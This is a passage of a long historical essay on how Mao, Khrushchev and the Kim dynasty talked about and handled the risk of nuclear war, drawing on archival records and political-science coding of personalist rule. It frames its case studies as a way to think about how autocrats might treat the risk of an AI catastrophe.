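# How Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims Reasoned About Nuclear War, and What It Suggests About Autocrats and AI Catastrophe

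## Personalist rule and the three nuclear leaderships

Mao Zedong led the People's Republic of China from its founding in 1949 until his death in 1976. Nikita Khrushchev led the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1964, and three generations of the Kim family have ruled North Korea since 1948. All of them faced a United States with enough nuclear weapons to wreck their countries, and all sought or commanded nuclear weapons themselves. Each had wide personal control over how his government responded to the danger.

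Historians disagree about what these rulers believed. A leader who speaks lightly of nuclear war may think his country would survive one, may think it will never come, or may understand the danger well and want his opponents to fear it more than he does. What these rulers believed has some bearing on how autocrats will treat the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control caused by advanced AI. Few other rulers so unconstrained have handled a technology that could have killed them along with everyone else.

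How much a ruler's private beliefs matter depends on who can overrule him, and political scientists have spent some effort on measuring that.

### What counts as personalist rule

Personalist rule is dictatorship in which one leader controls appointments, policy and the security services, and no party or army body can reliably restrain or remove him. The political scientist Barbara Geddes classed it separately in 1999 from rule by a dominant party and rule by the military as an institution. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, extended the scheme to 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They call a regime personalist when one man, soldier or civilian, has discretion over policy and personnel.

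A general heads a military regime if his fellow officers can constrain him, and a personalist one if he has jailed or killed the officers who might have done so. In a dominant-party regime, the party controls policy, the choice of leader and the security apparatus, and can sometimes constrain the leader. A regime is democratic in this scheme if the executive reaches office through reasonably fair and competitive elections in which at least a tenth of the population may vote, or through an elected assembly or constitutional succession. Party regimes, collegial juntas and democracies can all be institutionalized, meaning that established bodies can check, overrule or remove the leader.

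Jessica Weeks, a political scientist who studies how dictatorships go to war, uses plainer labels. In a 2018 interview, On Wisconsin's *Jessica Weeks*, her categories are bosses and strongmen (unchecked rulers), juntas (where officers have influence) and machines (where civilian party elites do). Her earlier article *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) makes these distinctions because insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader to account for a foolish war, while personalist dictatorships have no predictable mechanism for this.

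Coders do not try to judge a ruler's power in general. They answer narrow questions about observable things. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, a paper on which governments seek nuclear weapons, built an index from eight of them, drawn from Geddes's files:

- Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favour?
- Do specialists on the country regard the politburo, or its equivalent, as a rubber stamp?
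- Does the leader personally control the security forces?
- If there is a supporting party, does he choose most of its top committee?
- Does his successor or heir come from the first leader's family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group?
- Has he overturned the normal military hierarchy, or created new forces loyal to himself?
- Has the regime murdered, imprisoned or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions or groups?
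- If he came from the military, has he shut the officer corps out of most decisions?

None of the items in the list concerns the state's competence. Way and Weeks stress that a personalist regime can have the highly developed bureaucracy a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, and they give Stalin's Soviet Union as their example.

Older work gave each regime a single label for its whole life, an approach that drew sharp criticism. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, report Milan Svolik's objection that the categories overlap, leave gaps, and make it very hard to say when a party dictatorship has become a personal one. In China, for example, one label has to cover both Mao and the collective leadership that followed him. Newer work therefore treats personalism as a matter of degree that changes from year to year. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure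 autocratic rule*, estimates it as one of three separate dimensions, alongside party dominance and military rule, so a regime can score high on more than one.

### How far the Kims, Mao and Khrushchev fit

North Korea closely fits the model of personalist rule, though Kim Il Sung took about two decades to establish it. Song and Wright trace the process in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, using ten indicators grouped under leader, party and military. In 1946, the Soviet occupation gave Kim control of the only Korean armed force in the North. In December 1950, during the Korean War, he dismissed Mu Chong, the leading general of a rival faction with ties to China. By 1955 he had purged the former interior minister, Pak Il-u, and set up a Pyongyang garrison outside the normal chain of command.

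Kim Il Sung gained control of the party later. In 1956, soon after Khrushchev denounced Stalin, members of two factions tried to unseat Kim and failed. Moscow and Beijing sent a joint delegation to make him take the purged men back, but neither was willing to remove him, and Mao warned the Soviet envoy against trying. By 1961 the rival factions held less than a tenth of the seats on the Central Committee. By 1968, on Song and Wright's reading, the party simply approved Kim's decisions, and it could not stop him when he began grooming his son for the succession, as early as 1974.

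Even so, scholars disagree about how to classify North Korea. Several datasets list it as a civilian one-party state, because it has a ruling party and its leaders were not career officers. Geddes coded it as a hybrid of party and personalist rule. The disagreement is mostly about what the categories are for, since the party exists but does not constrain the Kims. Song and Wright's data stop in 2010, before Kim Jong Un took over, but Weeks told On Wisconsin that his was "the quintessential boss regime".

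Mao is harder to classify. The original Geddes typology classifies his rule, like Stalin's, as single-party. Way and Weeks, whose index gives more weight to the leader's own power and less to the structure around him, count both as personalist. Both classifications are defensible. The Chinese Communist Party and its army had developed together through two decades of guerrilla war, and they had a standing of their own that Kim Il Sung's new and quarrelling organisations lacked. Mao ruled through meetings, circulars and party congresses, but the meetings seldom went against him for long. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward at a party gathering in 1959, Mao had him dismissed.

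Mao's power also changed over time. Song and Wright find that it rose steeply during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, and that the party started to recover ground in the early 1970s. A congress in 1973 restored a group of vice-chairmen and ended his power to name a successor alone. After his death the party arrested his wife and her allies, whereas the North Korean party had accepted its leader's son as his successor. Mao was thus a less absolute ruler during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 than during the border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969. The index may understate declines like that of the early 1970s, because once its coders have seen a practice, they generally keep counting it until the leader leaves office.

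Khrushchev is the borderline case. Way and Weeks do not classify him as personalist, and Weeks treats the Soviet Union after Stalin as a "machine", the type she considers most peaceful. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, the party's top decision-making body, voted to remove him. He survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee, and his defeated rivals got minor posts rather than being shot, as they would have been under Stalin. No police force answered to him alone. His colleagues tried again in October 1964 and removed him.

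Yet for several years in between he headed both party and government, had driven his strongest opponents from the Presidium, and ran foreign policy much as he liked. A committee that can dismiss a leader after a failed gamble may still be unable to stop the gamble, or may hear of it too late, and with nuclear weapons that delay could matter more than the eventual dismissal. The coding questions capture colleagues' power to dismiss a leader much better than their power to stop him beforehand. Khrushchev therefore belongs in the comparison as a test of what happens when a dominant leader has colleagues to fear, rather than as a third example of unchecked rule.

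### Nuclear weapons and nuclear threats

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite a second stage in which light nuclei fuse, and designers can make that stage very large. The first Soviet weapon of this type, tested in 1955, yielded about 1.6 megatons, roughly a hundred times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The radius of a given level of blast grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a hundredfold increase multiplies the radius by about 4.6 and the area by about 22. That is enough to ruin a whole city instead of just its center, and it changed what leaders could plausibly say about surviving a war.

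Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. In principle, it works when the probability of retaliation, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds what the attacker could gain. That probability depends on whether the victim has a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and a surprise attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one independently. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one survives. A country content with a small force that is hard to find can deter one with a much larger force.

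Coercion goes further, using threats to make an opponent give something up or change course, as when Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe when the war would destroy the one who starts it. In brinkmanship, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed around 1960, a leader instead deliberately raises the shared risk of war, through mobilisations, deadlines or clashes that might run out of control, to make the other side give way first.

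How much risk a leader will accept depends on how bad he thinks nuclear war would be. Suppose backing down counts as zero, winning the dispute as a gain of 1, and nuclear war as a loss of 99. If the chance of war is *p*, standing firm is worth (1 − *p*) − 99*p*, or 1 − 100*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1 percent. A leader who rates the war as a loss of 9 will accept a chance of up to 10 percent. Nobody in the Kremlin or in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, did this sum, but it shows that a ruler may take a frightening risk either because he expects catastrophe to do relatively little harm or because he thinks it unlikely. Someone trying to restrain him would need different arguments in the two cases. Under personalist rule, both estimates are one man's, and his subordinates have reasons not to correct them.

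### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1948 | Kim Il Sung becomes premier of the new North Korean state |
| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test |
| October 1949 | Mao proclaims the People's Republic of China |
| September 1953 | Khrushchev becomes First Secretary of the Soviet party, six months after Stalin's death |
| November 1955 | First Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb |
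| 14 October 1964 | Khrushchev falls from power |
| 16 October 1964 | First Chinese atomic test |
| June 1967 | First Chinese test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb |
| September 1976 | Mao dies |
| July 1994 | Kim Il Sung dies and his son Kim Jong Il succeeds him |
| October 2006 | First North Korean nuclear test |
| December 2011 | Kim Jong Il dies and his son Kim Jong Un succeeds him |
| September 2017 | Sixth North Korean test, which Pyongyang announces as a hydrogen bomb |

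The leaders differed in when, and whether, they had nuclear weapons. Khrushchev had them throughout his time in power. Mao governed for fifteen years without any, so when he confronted a nuclear power in 1958, he had only a Soviet promise behind him. Kim Il Sung died twelve years before his country's first test. North Korea conducted six tests up to 2017, two under Kim Jong Il and four under Kim Jong Un.

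### The evidence and its weaknesses

The leaders' own statements are the most quotable evidence and the easiest to misread, because talk of nuclear war always has an audience. A weak state gains by seeming unafraid, and a ruler may tell an ally one thing and his generals another. The records are also uneven. Historians can read notes of Khrushchev's Presidium, but for Mao they rely on selected Chinese documents and on what foreign visitors and Soviet officials wrote down. For the Kims, they have mostly published material. *Saving Socialism* (2026) uses North Korean newspapers and magazines to reconstruct how the leadership understood the Soviet collapse, and finds that the leadership concluded it needed tighter ideological control and its own nuclear weapons programme. Such sources show the official line but reveal little about private doubts. The Wilson Center's *Understanding the North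 Korean Regime* lists first-hand accounts of Kim Jong Il from relatives, close advisers, a South Korean film couple and a Japanese sushi chef. Some had fled him, and few had reason to know his thinking on nuclear war.

A leader's conduct in a crisis is better evidence than his speeches because it is harder to fake. When he halts a bombardment or turns ships around, he gives something up. But one act often fits several motives, and a retreat may reflect fear of war, pressure from colleagues or the fact that he had got what he wanted. The sample is also biased. Every crisis on record ended without a nuclear exchange, so a prudent leader and a lucky one can look the same.

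Arsenals and launch rules reflect choices that a government kept up and paid for over years. A ruler who believed he could fight and win a nuclear war would probably build a different arsenal from one who only wanted to be left alone. But poverty and technical difficulty also keep arsenals small, whatever the ruler believes, and the rules on who may launch are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

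Comparing leaders can help separate a leader's influence from that of the political system, and statistical studies link personalist rule with more wars and more nuclear programmes. But there are very few cases among nuclear-armed states. The three Kims are not fully independent observations, because they share a family, a state and an enemy. Mao's China and Khrushchev's Soviet Union differed in wealth, geography and arsenal size, as well as in how freely their leaders ruled.

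## What Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims said about nuclear war

Mao spoke unusually freely about nuclear war. Over nearly twenty years, he talked about it to listeners who included an American journalist, an Indian prime minister, a Finnish diplomat and a hall full of foreign communists. People usually quote two or three of his most alarming sentences without mentioning who heard them or what he said next.

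### The "paper tiger" interview, 1946

In August 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Mao gave an interview to the American journalist Anna Louise Strong in Yan'an, the Communists' base in north-west China. His army was fighting a civil war against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, whom the United States supported. Strong asked what would happen if the Americans used the bomb on the Soviet Union from bases in Iceland, Okinawa and China. In the official text, *Talk with the American Correspondent Anna Louise Strong* (1946), Mao replies that the bomb is "a paper tiger which the U.S. reactionaries use to scare people". He then concedes that it is a weapon of mass slaughter, which most quotations leave out, but says that people decide wars, whatever new weapons appear.

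Besides the bomb, Mao applied the phrase to the tsar, Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese empire, all of whom had looked strong and fallen. He also applied it to Chiang and his American backers, who he thought would fall too. He predicted that the United States would be unable to attack the Soviet Union until it had subdued the vast zone of capitalist and colonial countries between them, and he thought most talk of a coming war was a smokescreen. Frederick Gruin, TIME's correspondent in Nanjing, reported that in Strong's last conversation with Mao before she left Yan'an, Mao said only childish people believed the talk of atomic warfare.

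China Daily's *China is where I wanted to stay forever* (2021), a Chinese state account of Strong's visits, reports that Mao's remarks to her became rallying calls among troops and civilians. In *All Reactionaries Are Paper Tigers* (1957), an extract from a speech in Moscow, Mao admits that in 1946 he had himself worried about whether his side could win. In the longer text of that speech, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957), he explains the paper tiger slogan as a rule of method. A revolutionary should despise his enemies as a whole and over the long run, but take each of them seriously in each fight. Mao says that anyone who forgot the second half would become an adventurist.

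### The argument with Nehru, 1954

In October 1954, when both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, visited Beijing. He spent the evening of the 23rd with Mao and several of Mao's senior colleagues, and both sides took notes. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds the Chinese version, *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's Second Meeting with Nehru* (1954), and extracts from the Indian one, *Minutes of Talks with Mao Tse-tung, Beijing, 23 October 1954* (1954). The two agree closely enough to trust on the main points.

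Mao said that China needed several decades of peace to develop. He argued that a third world war would not benefit the United States, because war forces governments to mobilise their people, who may then start a revolution. The two world wars had enriched America, but they had also brought communists to power and weakened the colonial empires, and he thought another would put most of the world into revolt. The bomb did not change his reasoning. He thought it differed from swords and guns only in how many people it would kill. According to the Chinese minutes, he put the dead of a third world war in the hundreds of millions. Since both camps had the bomb, he expected their losses to balance and the soldiers to settle the outcome. He concluded that nobody should start such a war.

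Nehru answered that on this argument war was bad and should be avoided, yet was welcome if it came. He chaired India's atomic energy committee and had some scientific training, and he also disagreed with Mao about the new weapons, which he said differed from older ones in quality as well as in the number they killed. He said each side could destroy the other's administrative, military and industrial centers within weeks. If the trained people died, the survivors would have to start from nothing. Organized government might disappear, leaving nobody with the authority to make peace, so the fighting could go on without end. In the Indian minutes, he adds that the hydrogen bomb sets off a chain reaction nobody can control. Hydrogen bombs do not work that way, though he may have been thinking of the radioactive fallout from an American test that March.

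Mao conceded that the weapons differed in quality and said he had been speaking only of how wars end. But he did not think many countries would be left without governments, because any survivors would form new ones. He also doubted that bombing could destroy China completely or sink it to the ocean floor. He admitted that a war would wreck the Five-Year Plan, on which China was spending all its money.

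Mao and Nehru thus disagreed about what a country needs to recover. Mao counted survivors, but Nehru asked whether they would still have engineers, factories and somebody able to order a ceasefire, which a headcount doesn't show. Mao's evidence came from two wars that had left most of the world's cities and governments standing.

Late in the conversation, Nehru said that some future invention, perhaps a death ray, might let a few people do enormous damage. Mao replied that the owner of such a weapon would fear the weapon itself, rivals who also had it, and revolution. Nehru then mentioned that a machine could already play chess. He said somebody might build one to fight, and it might fight better than humans. Mao answered that the two countries should work together to prevent war, and did not take up the idea of a fighting machine.

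### The Finnish ambassador, 1955

Three months later, on 28 January 1955, Mao made his most extravagant remark to Carl-Johan Sundström, Finland's first ambassador to Beijing, during a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. According to the official summary, *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955), Mao accused American warmongers of contemplating atomic war. He said China, with 600 million people and 9.6 million square kilometres, was too big for America's "small stack of atom bombs" to annihilate. Even if the bombs could blow up the Earth, he added, this would hardly matter to the universe, though "it might be a major event for the solar system".

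The sentence is an absurd boast rather than a real argument, since China would be destroyed along with the Earth and Mao would have no reason left for confidence. A neutral diplomat was a good audience for it because he could be expected to repeat it. Mao had just stated two principles, that China did not want war and that it would strike back if invaded. He went on to say that a third world war lasting eight or ten years would finish off the ruling classes of America and Britain, and that the sooner they started one, the sooner they would disappear.

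*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), a study of Khrushchev's nuclear thinking, cites the solar-system line as an example of how Mao repeatedly played down the danger. The nuclear-policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) places the line in the tradition of the paper tiger, as a refusal to show timidity before a wild beast. Mao's government still took the bomb seriously. Three days after the meeting, Premier Zhou Enlai told the State Council that China needed to "master atomic energy" with Soviet technical help (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, 1955).

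### The Moscow speech, 1957

On 18 November 1957, Mao spoke in Moscow to delegates from more than sixty communist parties, with Khrushchev in the hall. The Soviet Union had just put two satellites into orbit, ahead of the Americans. Mao wanted to persuade the delegates that the "East Wind" now prevailed over the "West Wind", and that too many comrades were still in awe of American steel and aircraft. He raised nuclear deaths as an aside to this argument.

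The *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957) is the fullest version, which the historian Sergey Radchenko translated into English from a Russian archival text. Because the speech was translated twice, individual words may not be exact. Before discussing casualties, Mao said the bottom line of the speech was that they needed fifteen years of peace. In that time, Khrushchev expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States, and Mao thought China might overtake Britain. After that, Mao said, nobody would dare to fight them. He then turned to the worst case, which the Chinese Politburo had discussed several times.

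A nuclear war might kill a third of the world's roughly 2.7 billion people, or 900 million, and Mao thought even this estimate too low if the bombs really fell. He called the prospect "very scary" but said it "would not be that bad even if it were a half", or 1.35 billion, because the socialist countries had not wanted the war and the imperialists were imposing it. He reasoned that half of humanity would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would grow back in fifty or a hundred years.

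A population of 1,350 million would have to grow by about 1.4 percent a year to double in fifty years, or by about 0.7 percent a year to double in a century. Both rates are possible, since the world's population was growing faster than that in the 1950s. But this reasoning assumes that survivors would have working farms, transport and medicine, which Nehru had doubted.

In the speech, Mao described Nehru as more pessimistic than himself and claimed to have told him that half of humanity would survive. Neither set of minutes from 23 October 1954 records him saying this. He may have said it at another point in the visit or embellished the story.

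Mao later edited the speech, and the changes are revealing.

| Subject | Unedited translation | Text as Mao edited it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths | A third, or 900 million, which may be too low; perhaps half | A third, or half if it is more |
| Mao's reaction | "Very scary", but half "would not be that bad" | No word of fear; half would die "if the worst came to the worst" |
| The man who disagreed | Nehru, who is more pessimistic than Mao | An unnamed foreign statesman, who thinks all of humanity would die |
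| Fearing war every day | No harm in it | No help if war comes anyway |
| China's wishes | Fifteen years of peace | Fifteen years of peace, with an added statement that China desires peace |
| Whether war will come | Left open | It will not break out, because the East Wind prevails |

In the edited text, Mao seems both more peaceful and less afraid, and his opponent's view is more extreme than Nehru's in either record of the 1954 talk. Translation may explain some of the differences, but hardly the change of Nehru's name. The official *Selected Works* extract omits the passage on casualties and begins with the remarks on paper tigers that follow it.

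The passage was therefore not a public threat. UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964), written the day after China's first nuclear test, noted that Mao had never said such things publicly. It carried a second-hand account in which he told a Yugoslav visitor in 1957 that China would still have many people left after losing 300 million. That was roughly half of China's population, the same proportion as in Moscow.

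### Yudin, Khrushchev and Edgar Snow

Three months after the Moscow speech, Mao sounded quite different. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation of Mao Zedong with Soviet Ambassador Pavel Yudin (Excerpt)* (1958) records him saying on 28 February that it was inconceivable that anything could come of fighting an atomic war. He said four hydrogen bombs would probably destroy West Germany completely, and a few would be enough to destroy Britain. He expected the two camps to ban hydrogen weapons, as governments had earlier banned chemical ones, because the capitalists feared such a war too. He had an interest in a ban, since the large armies of the socialist countries would count for more without nuclear weapons.

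When Khrushchev visited Beijing that summer, Mao told him on 2 August that war was terrible but that there was nothing to fear if the imperialists unleashed one, according to the Soviet record, *Third Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with Mao Zedong* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1958). Mao said that China had only grenades, but the Soviet Union had atomic bombs. If war destroyed what the Chinese had built, he said, they would rebuild it better once capitalism was gone. He repeated that China did not want war. Khrushchev agreed with much of this and said that capitalism would perish in the next war. But when Mao described plans to teach the whole population to use weapons, Khrushchev warned him against inducing hysteria in their adversaries.

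Mao did not expect the war he was describing. He reckoned, crudely, that because there had been twenty years between the world wars and only thirteen since the second, peace was secure for another seven.

Mao made his last long statement on nuclear war to Edgar Snow, an American journalist he had known since the 1930s, on 9 January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test. By agreement, *Interview with Mao* paraphrases most of the conversation, based on Snow's memory and a written record kept by another person in the room. Mao now called the paper tiger a figure of speech and said that of course the bomb could kill people. He did not think nuclear war was a good thing, and said that anyone who had to fight should use conventional weapons. He also said China did not want many bombs, which were useless because probably no nation dared use them.

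Snow also asked about the report that China feared the bomb less because a few hundred million Chinese would survive. Mao said he could not remember saying anything like that but might have. He would not deny it, and he did not want Snow to deny it for him. He then described an American expedition to Bikini, where the United States had tested its weapons. He said the scientists had found mice, fish and birds flourishing there, and that to the birds the bomb was a paper tiger, though he conceded that humans might have less stamina.

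### Why Mao talked this way

Mao's words do not prove that he was indifferent to how many people died, although the Moscow passage has convinced many readers that he was. He did say that the death of half the world would not be so bad, and he later struck out the only words of fear in the passage. But in the same speech he asked for fifteen years of peace, and in each of the major statements from 1954 to 1965 he said that China did not want war or that war was not a good thing. During the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, he kept to policies that were starving millions of peasants, which is better evidence of indifference than anything he said about nuclear weapons.

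Another explanation is that a weak state could not let itself look frightened. Stalin talked in much the same way before he had a bomb. In September 1946, a month after the Strong interview, he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, according to PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators*. He was then spending heavily on a bomb of his own. This explanation fits the Strong interview and the remark to the Finnish ambassador very well. It would also explain why Mao spoke more mildly to Snow, once China had tested a weapon, and why he refused to dispel a rumour that made China look hard to intimidate.

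That explanation works less well for Mao's talks with Nehru and the communist delegates, who were not threatening him. He may have wanted Moscow to stand up to the Americans more firmly. But he also told an Indian, a Finn and a Russian that the First World War had produced the Soviet Union, the Second had produced communist China, and a third would finish capitalism. The consistency suggests that he believed this theory of history. It did not give him a reason to start a war, since he thought that socialism was winning anyway and that fifteen years of peace would make it unbeatable.

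China's weakness and Mao's ideology together explain most of what he said. His reasoning was weakest when he generalised from earlier wars to nuclear ones. He knew what a hydrogen bomb could do to West Germany, but he did not apply that knowledge to the question of who would govern, feed and organise the survivors, even after Nehru had asked him directly.

### How Khrushchev changed his mind

Khrushchev started out closer to Mao's view than his later reputation suggests. Soviet doctrine was that imperialism made great wars inevitable and that socialism would win the next one. Craig and Radchenko report that as late as March 1955, Khrushchev told the Indonesian ambassador that you could not fight with bombs alone and needed people.

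By 1953, Soviet leaders were receiving alarming information about nuclear weapons. That year, officials circulated an American magazine article, "How Hellish is the H-bomb?", to twenty-three senior figures as a top-secret document, although the magazine was on public sale in the United States. Georgy Malenkov, who had become prime minister on Stalin's death, was the first to act on such reports, ordering a study in July 1953 of how to protect the population in a nuclear war. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with a yield of 15 megatons, three times what its designers had predicted. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and killed a man on a Japanese fishing boat. On 12 March, Malenkov said in a public speech that a war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilization.

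Soviet physicists were drawing the same conclusion, as Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). Late that March, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and three colleagues drafted an article that was nominally a reply to President Eisenhower's plan for sharing peaceful atomic energy. They wrote that one hydrogen bomb could destroy all the buildings within 10 to 15 kilometres and that defence was practically impossible. They estimated that about a hundred such bombs would make life impossible over the whole globe. This estimate was probably much too pessimistic, but nobody in the leadership was equipped to correct it.

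The minister in charge of the project sent the draft to Khrushchev on 1 April. According to a book by his son Sergei, Khrushchev was surprised and telephoned Kurchatov, who told him that the draft understated the danger. Someone then stopped its publication, presumably Khrushchev, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, or both.

Khrushchev and Malenkov were rivals for Stalin's position, and Malenkov's honesty about nuclear war gave Khrushchev a way to attack him. Under criticism from Khrushchev and Molotov, Malenkov recanted within weeks and said that a nuclear attack by the West would lead to the collapse of capitalism. At a Central Committee meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev still called Malenkov's original remark about civilization "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and suggested handing out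 coffins instead. Craig and Radchenko relate that the Central Committee laughed at this. Malenkov soon lost the premiership.

Khrushchev later told a simpler story. PBS quotes him, without naming the original source, as saying that he could not sleep for several days after he became First Secretary and "learned all the facts of nuclear power". He said he slept again once he had decided that the weapons could never be used. PBS dates the briefing to September 1953. If that is right, he was already convinced when he attacked Malenkov for saying much the same thing. He may have hidden what he knew in order to beat a rival, or he may have later made a gradual change of mind sound sudden. Smirnov and Zubok leave open whether the attack was a manoeuvre or a sign of real loyalty to doctrine. Craig and Radchenko put the decisive shift at the end of 1955, which fits the documents better than Khrushchev's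 own account.

The documents show how the official language changed. In July 1955, before a summit in Geneva, the leadership deleted a sentence admitting that nuclear war would devastate the Soviet Union along with everyone else. On 22 November, Soviet scientists tested their first two-stage hydrogen bomb. They had reduced its yield by at least 500 kilotons for fear of doing too much damage. It still destroyed almost everything within 5 kilometres, and observers could see effects 300 to 400 kilometres away. In December, when the Presidium debated a proposed treaty with the United States, it altered much of the draft but kept a passage saying that atomic war put the people of all countries in similar danger.

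Khrushchev abandoned the doctrine of inevitable war at the Twentieth Party Congress on 14 February 1956. He told the delegates that the choice was peaceful coexistence or "the most destructive war in history", with no third way. He argued that the socialist camp had become strong enough to stop the imperialists from starting a war. This argument let him change the doctrine without admitting that his rival Malenkov, who had by then been sidelined, had been right.

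Khrushchev feared nuclear war but kept threatening people with it. When he announced the new Soviet bomb, he said he would be glad if such weapons never exploded over cities. He then added, according to TIME's *Foreign Relations Another Bomb*, "Let them affect the nerves of those who want to unleash war." At a meeting with an Iranian parliamentary delegation on 13 January 1956, Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet head of state, said that modern weapons would kill everyone within a few generations. Khrushchev did not contradict him, and spoke of the danger himself. In the same conversation, Khrushchev asked the Iranians, whose country had joined a Western alliance, whether they would find it interesting to catch several hydrogen bombs.

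That November, during the Suez crisis, Moscow hinted at missile attacks on Britain and France unless they stopped their invasion of Egypt. Both countries withdrew, and although Craig and Radchenko argue that their withdrawal had nothing to do with the threat, Khrushchev credited it for years afterwards. At almost the same time as he learned that nuclear war would be ruinous, he wrongly concluded that nuclear threats worked. Mao drew the same conclusion in his Moscow speech, telling the delegates that the Soviet comrades had said a word and the fighting had stopped.

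Khrushchev's understanding of nuclear war also depended on rivals and scientists who knew things he did not, and the leadership still took about two years to say openly what Malenkov had said in March 1954. The scientists reported the danger promptly, but the struggle for power caused a delay because anyone who admitted the danger gave his opponents a way to attack him.

### The Kims

The record for the Kims is much thinner. Kim Il Sung spent his last years denying that he wanted nuclear weapons at all.

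In a story usually set in the early 1990s, Kim Il Sung asks his generals what they will do if they lose a war with the United States. They say they will win. When he presses them, his son Kim Jong Il answers that he would destroy the Earth, because an Earth without North Korea would be worthless. The story comes from defectors and North Korean propaganda, in versions that differ in date and wording, and no minutes of the meeting have surfaced.

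The story reads like a court legend, in which the old king sets a test, the courtiers fail and the heir gives the right answer. The regime was then presenting Kim Jong Il to the army as its commander, and such a story would have helped. North Korea had yet to test a bomb and could not have carried out the threat. The story is reasonable evidence of the resolve the regime wanted its officers, and perhaps its enemies, to see in him, but weak evidence of what he believed, or even that he said it. In Mao's statements China always survived and socialism won, whereas this threat begins with North Korea's defeat and leaves no survivors.

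Kim Jong Un has made his threats in his own name. In his New Year address for 2018, he said that the whole United States was within range and that the nuclear button was always on his desk. He also promised not to use the weapons unless hostile forces violated the country's sovereignty or interests. At a military parade in April 2022, he went further, saying that his nuclear forces had a second mission beyond deterring war if anyone tried to violate the state's fundamental interests. A law adopted that September set out conditions for nuclear use.

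In private, Kim Jong Un has sounded much gentler. Andrew Kim, a former CIA officer who went to Pyongyang with Mike Pompeo in 2018, said in a 2019 lecture at Stanford that Kim Jong Un had told Pompeo he was a father and did not want his children to carry nuclear weapons on their backs all their lives. Moon Jae-in, South Korea's president at the time, wrote in his 2024 memoir that Kim Jong Un had made a similar remark to him about his own daughter and had said he had no intention of using the weapons.

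Both reports come from men who had a large stake in negotiating with Kim, and Kim was then seeking relief from sanctions, so he had good reason to present himself as a worried father. But his public threats also had a purpose, and most of them were conditional. A ruler who thought nuclear war would destroy him and wanted the Americans to keep their distance could have said all of these things sincerely, except perhaps that he wished to be rid of the weapons.

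### Words and the risk of war

It is hard to infer the risks a ruler would accept from what he said, even for Mao, whose remarks fill far more pages. Mao expected nuclear war to do less harm than Nehru did, because he thought there would be a functioning socialist world afterwards. He also thought such a war was unlikely, and either belief could have made him bold. He told Yudin that the capitalists feared atomic war, told Khrushchev that peace would last until 1965, and told Snow that probably no nation would dare to use the bomb.

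Nearly everything Mao said also concerned a war that the other side had imposed. Even if he meant what he said about surviving such a war, that doesn't show how far he would go in provoking one. On 23 August 1958, three weeks after he assured Khrushchev that China wanted peace, his artillery opened fire on islands that the Nationalists held off the Chinese coast, and he had not told Khrushchev in advance.

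## How Mao behaved in the crises of 1958 and 1969

In August 1958 Mao's artillery shelled Jinmen (also called Kinmen or Quemoy) and Mazu, islands a few kilometres off Fujian province on China's south-east coast. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had kept the islands when they fled to Taiwan in 1949. The United States promised in a 1954 treaty to defend Taiwan, but left unclear whether it would fight for the smaller islands. China's only nuclear protection was its 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union.

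### Shelling Jinmen, 1958

Mao had nearly attacked a month earlier. On 27 July, after a sleepless night, he wrote to his defence minister and another senior general, telling them to hold off for several days and watch how things developed (*Letter, Mao Zedong to Peng Dehuai and Huang Kecheng*, 1958). The plan was still on hold when Khrushchev's visit to Beijing began four days later.

Accounts of Mao's motives differ. Wu Lengxi, the head of the official news agency, recalled Mao saying that the bombardment was partly a response to events in the Middle East, where American troops had landed in Lebanon in mid-July. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls it "reckless military adventurism" meant to show off Mao's support for revolution abroad. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2008), Mao acted because he was tired of Nationalist attacks on Fujian and feared that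 Chiang would try something bigger before his presidential term ran out.

The historians Thomas Christensen and Chen Jian stress domestic politics. Mao was launching the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to industrialise China within a few years, and a foreign threat helped him mobilise the peasants. The timing fits, because the shelling began while the leaders were holding their August conference at Beidaihe. Wu writes in *Inside Story of the Decision Making during the Shelling of Jinmen* that they had called the conference to discuss industry and later added the people's communes to the agenda.

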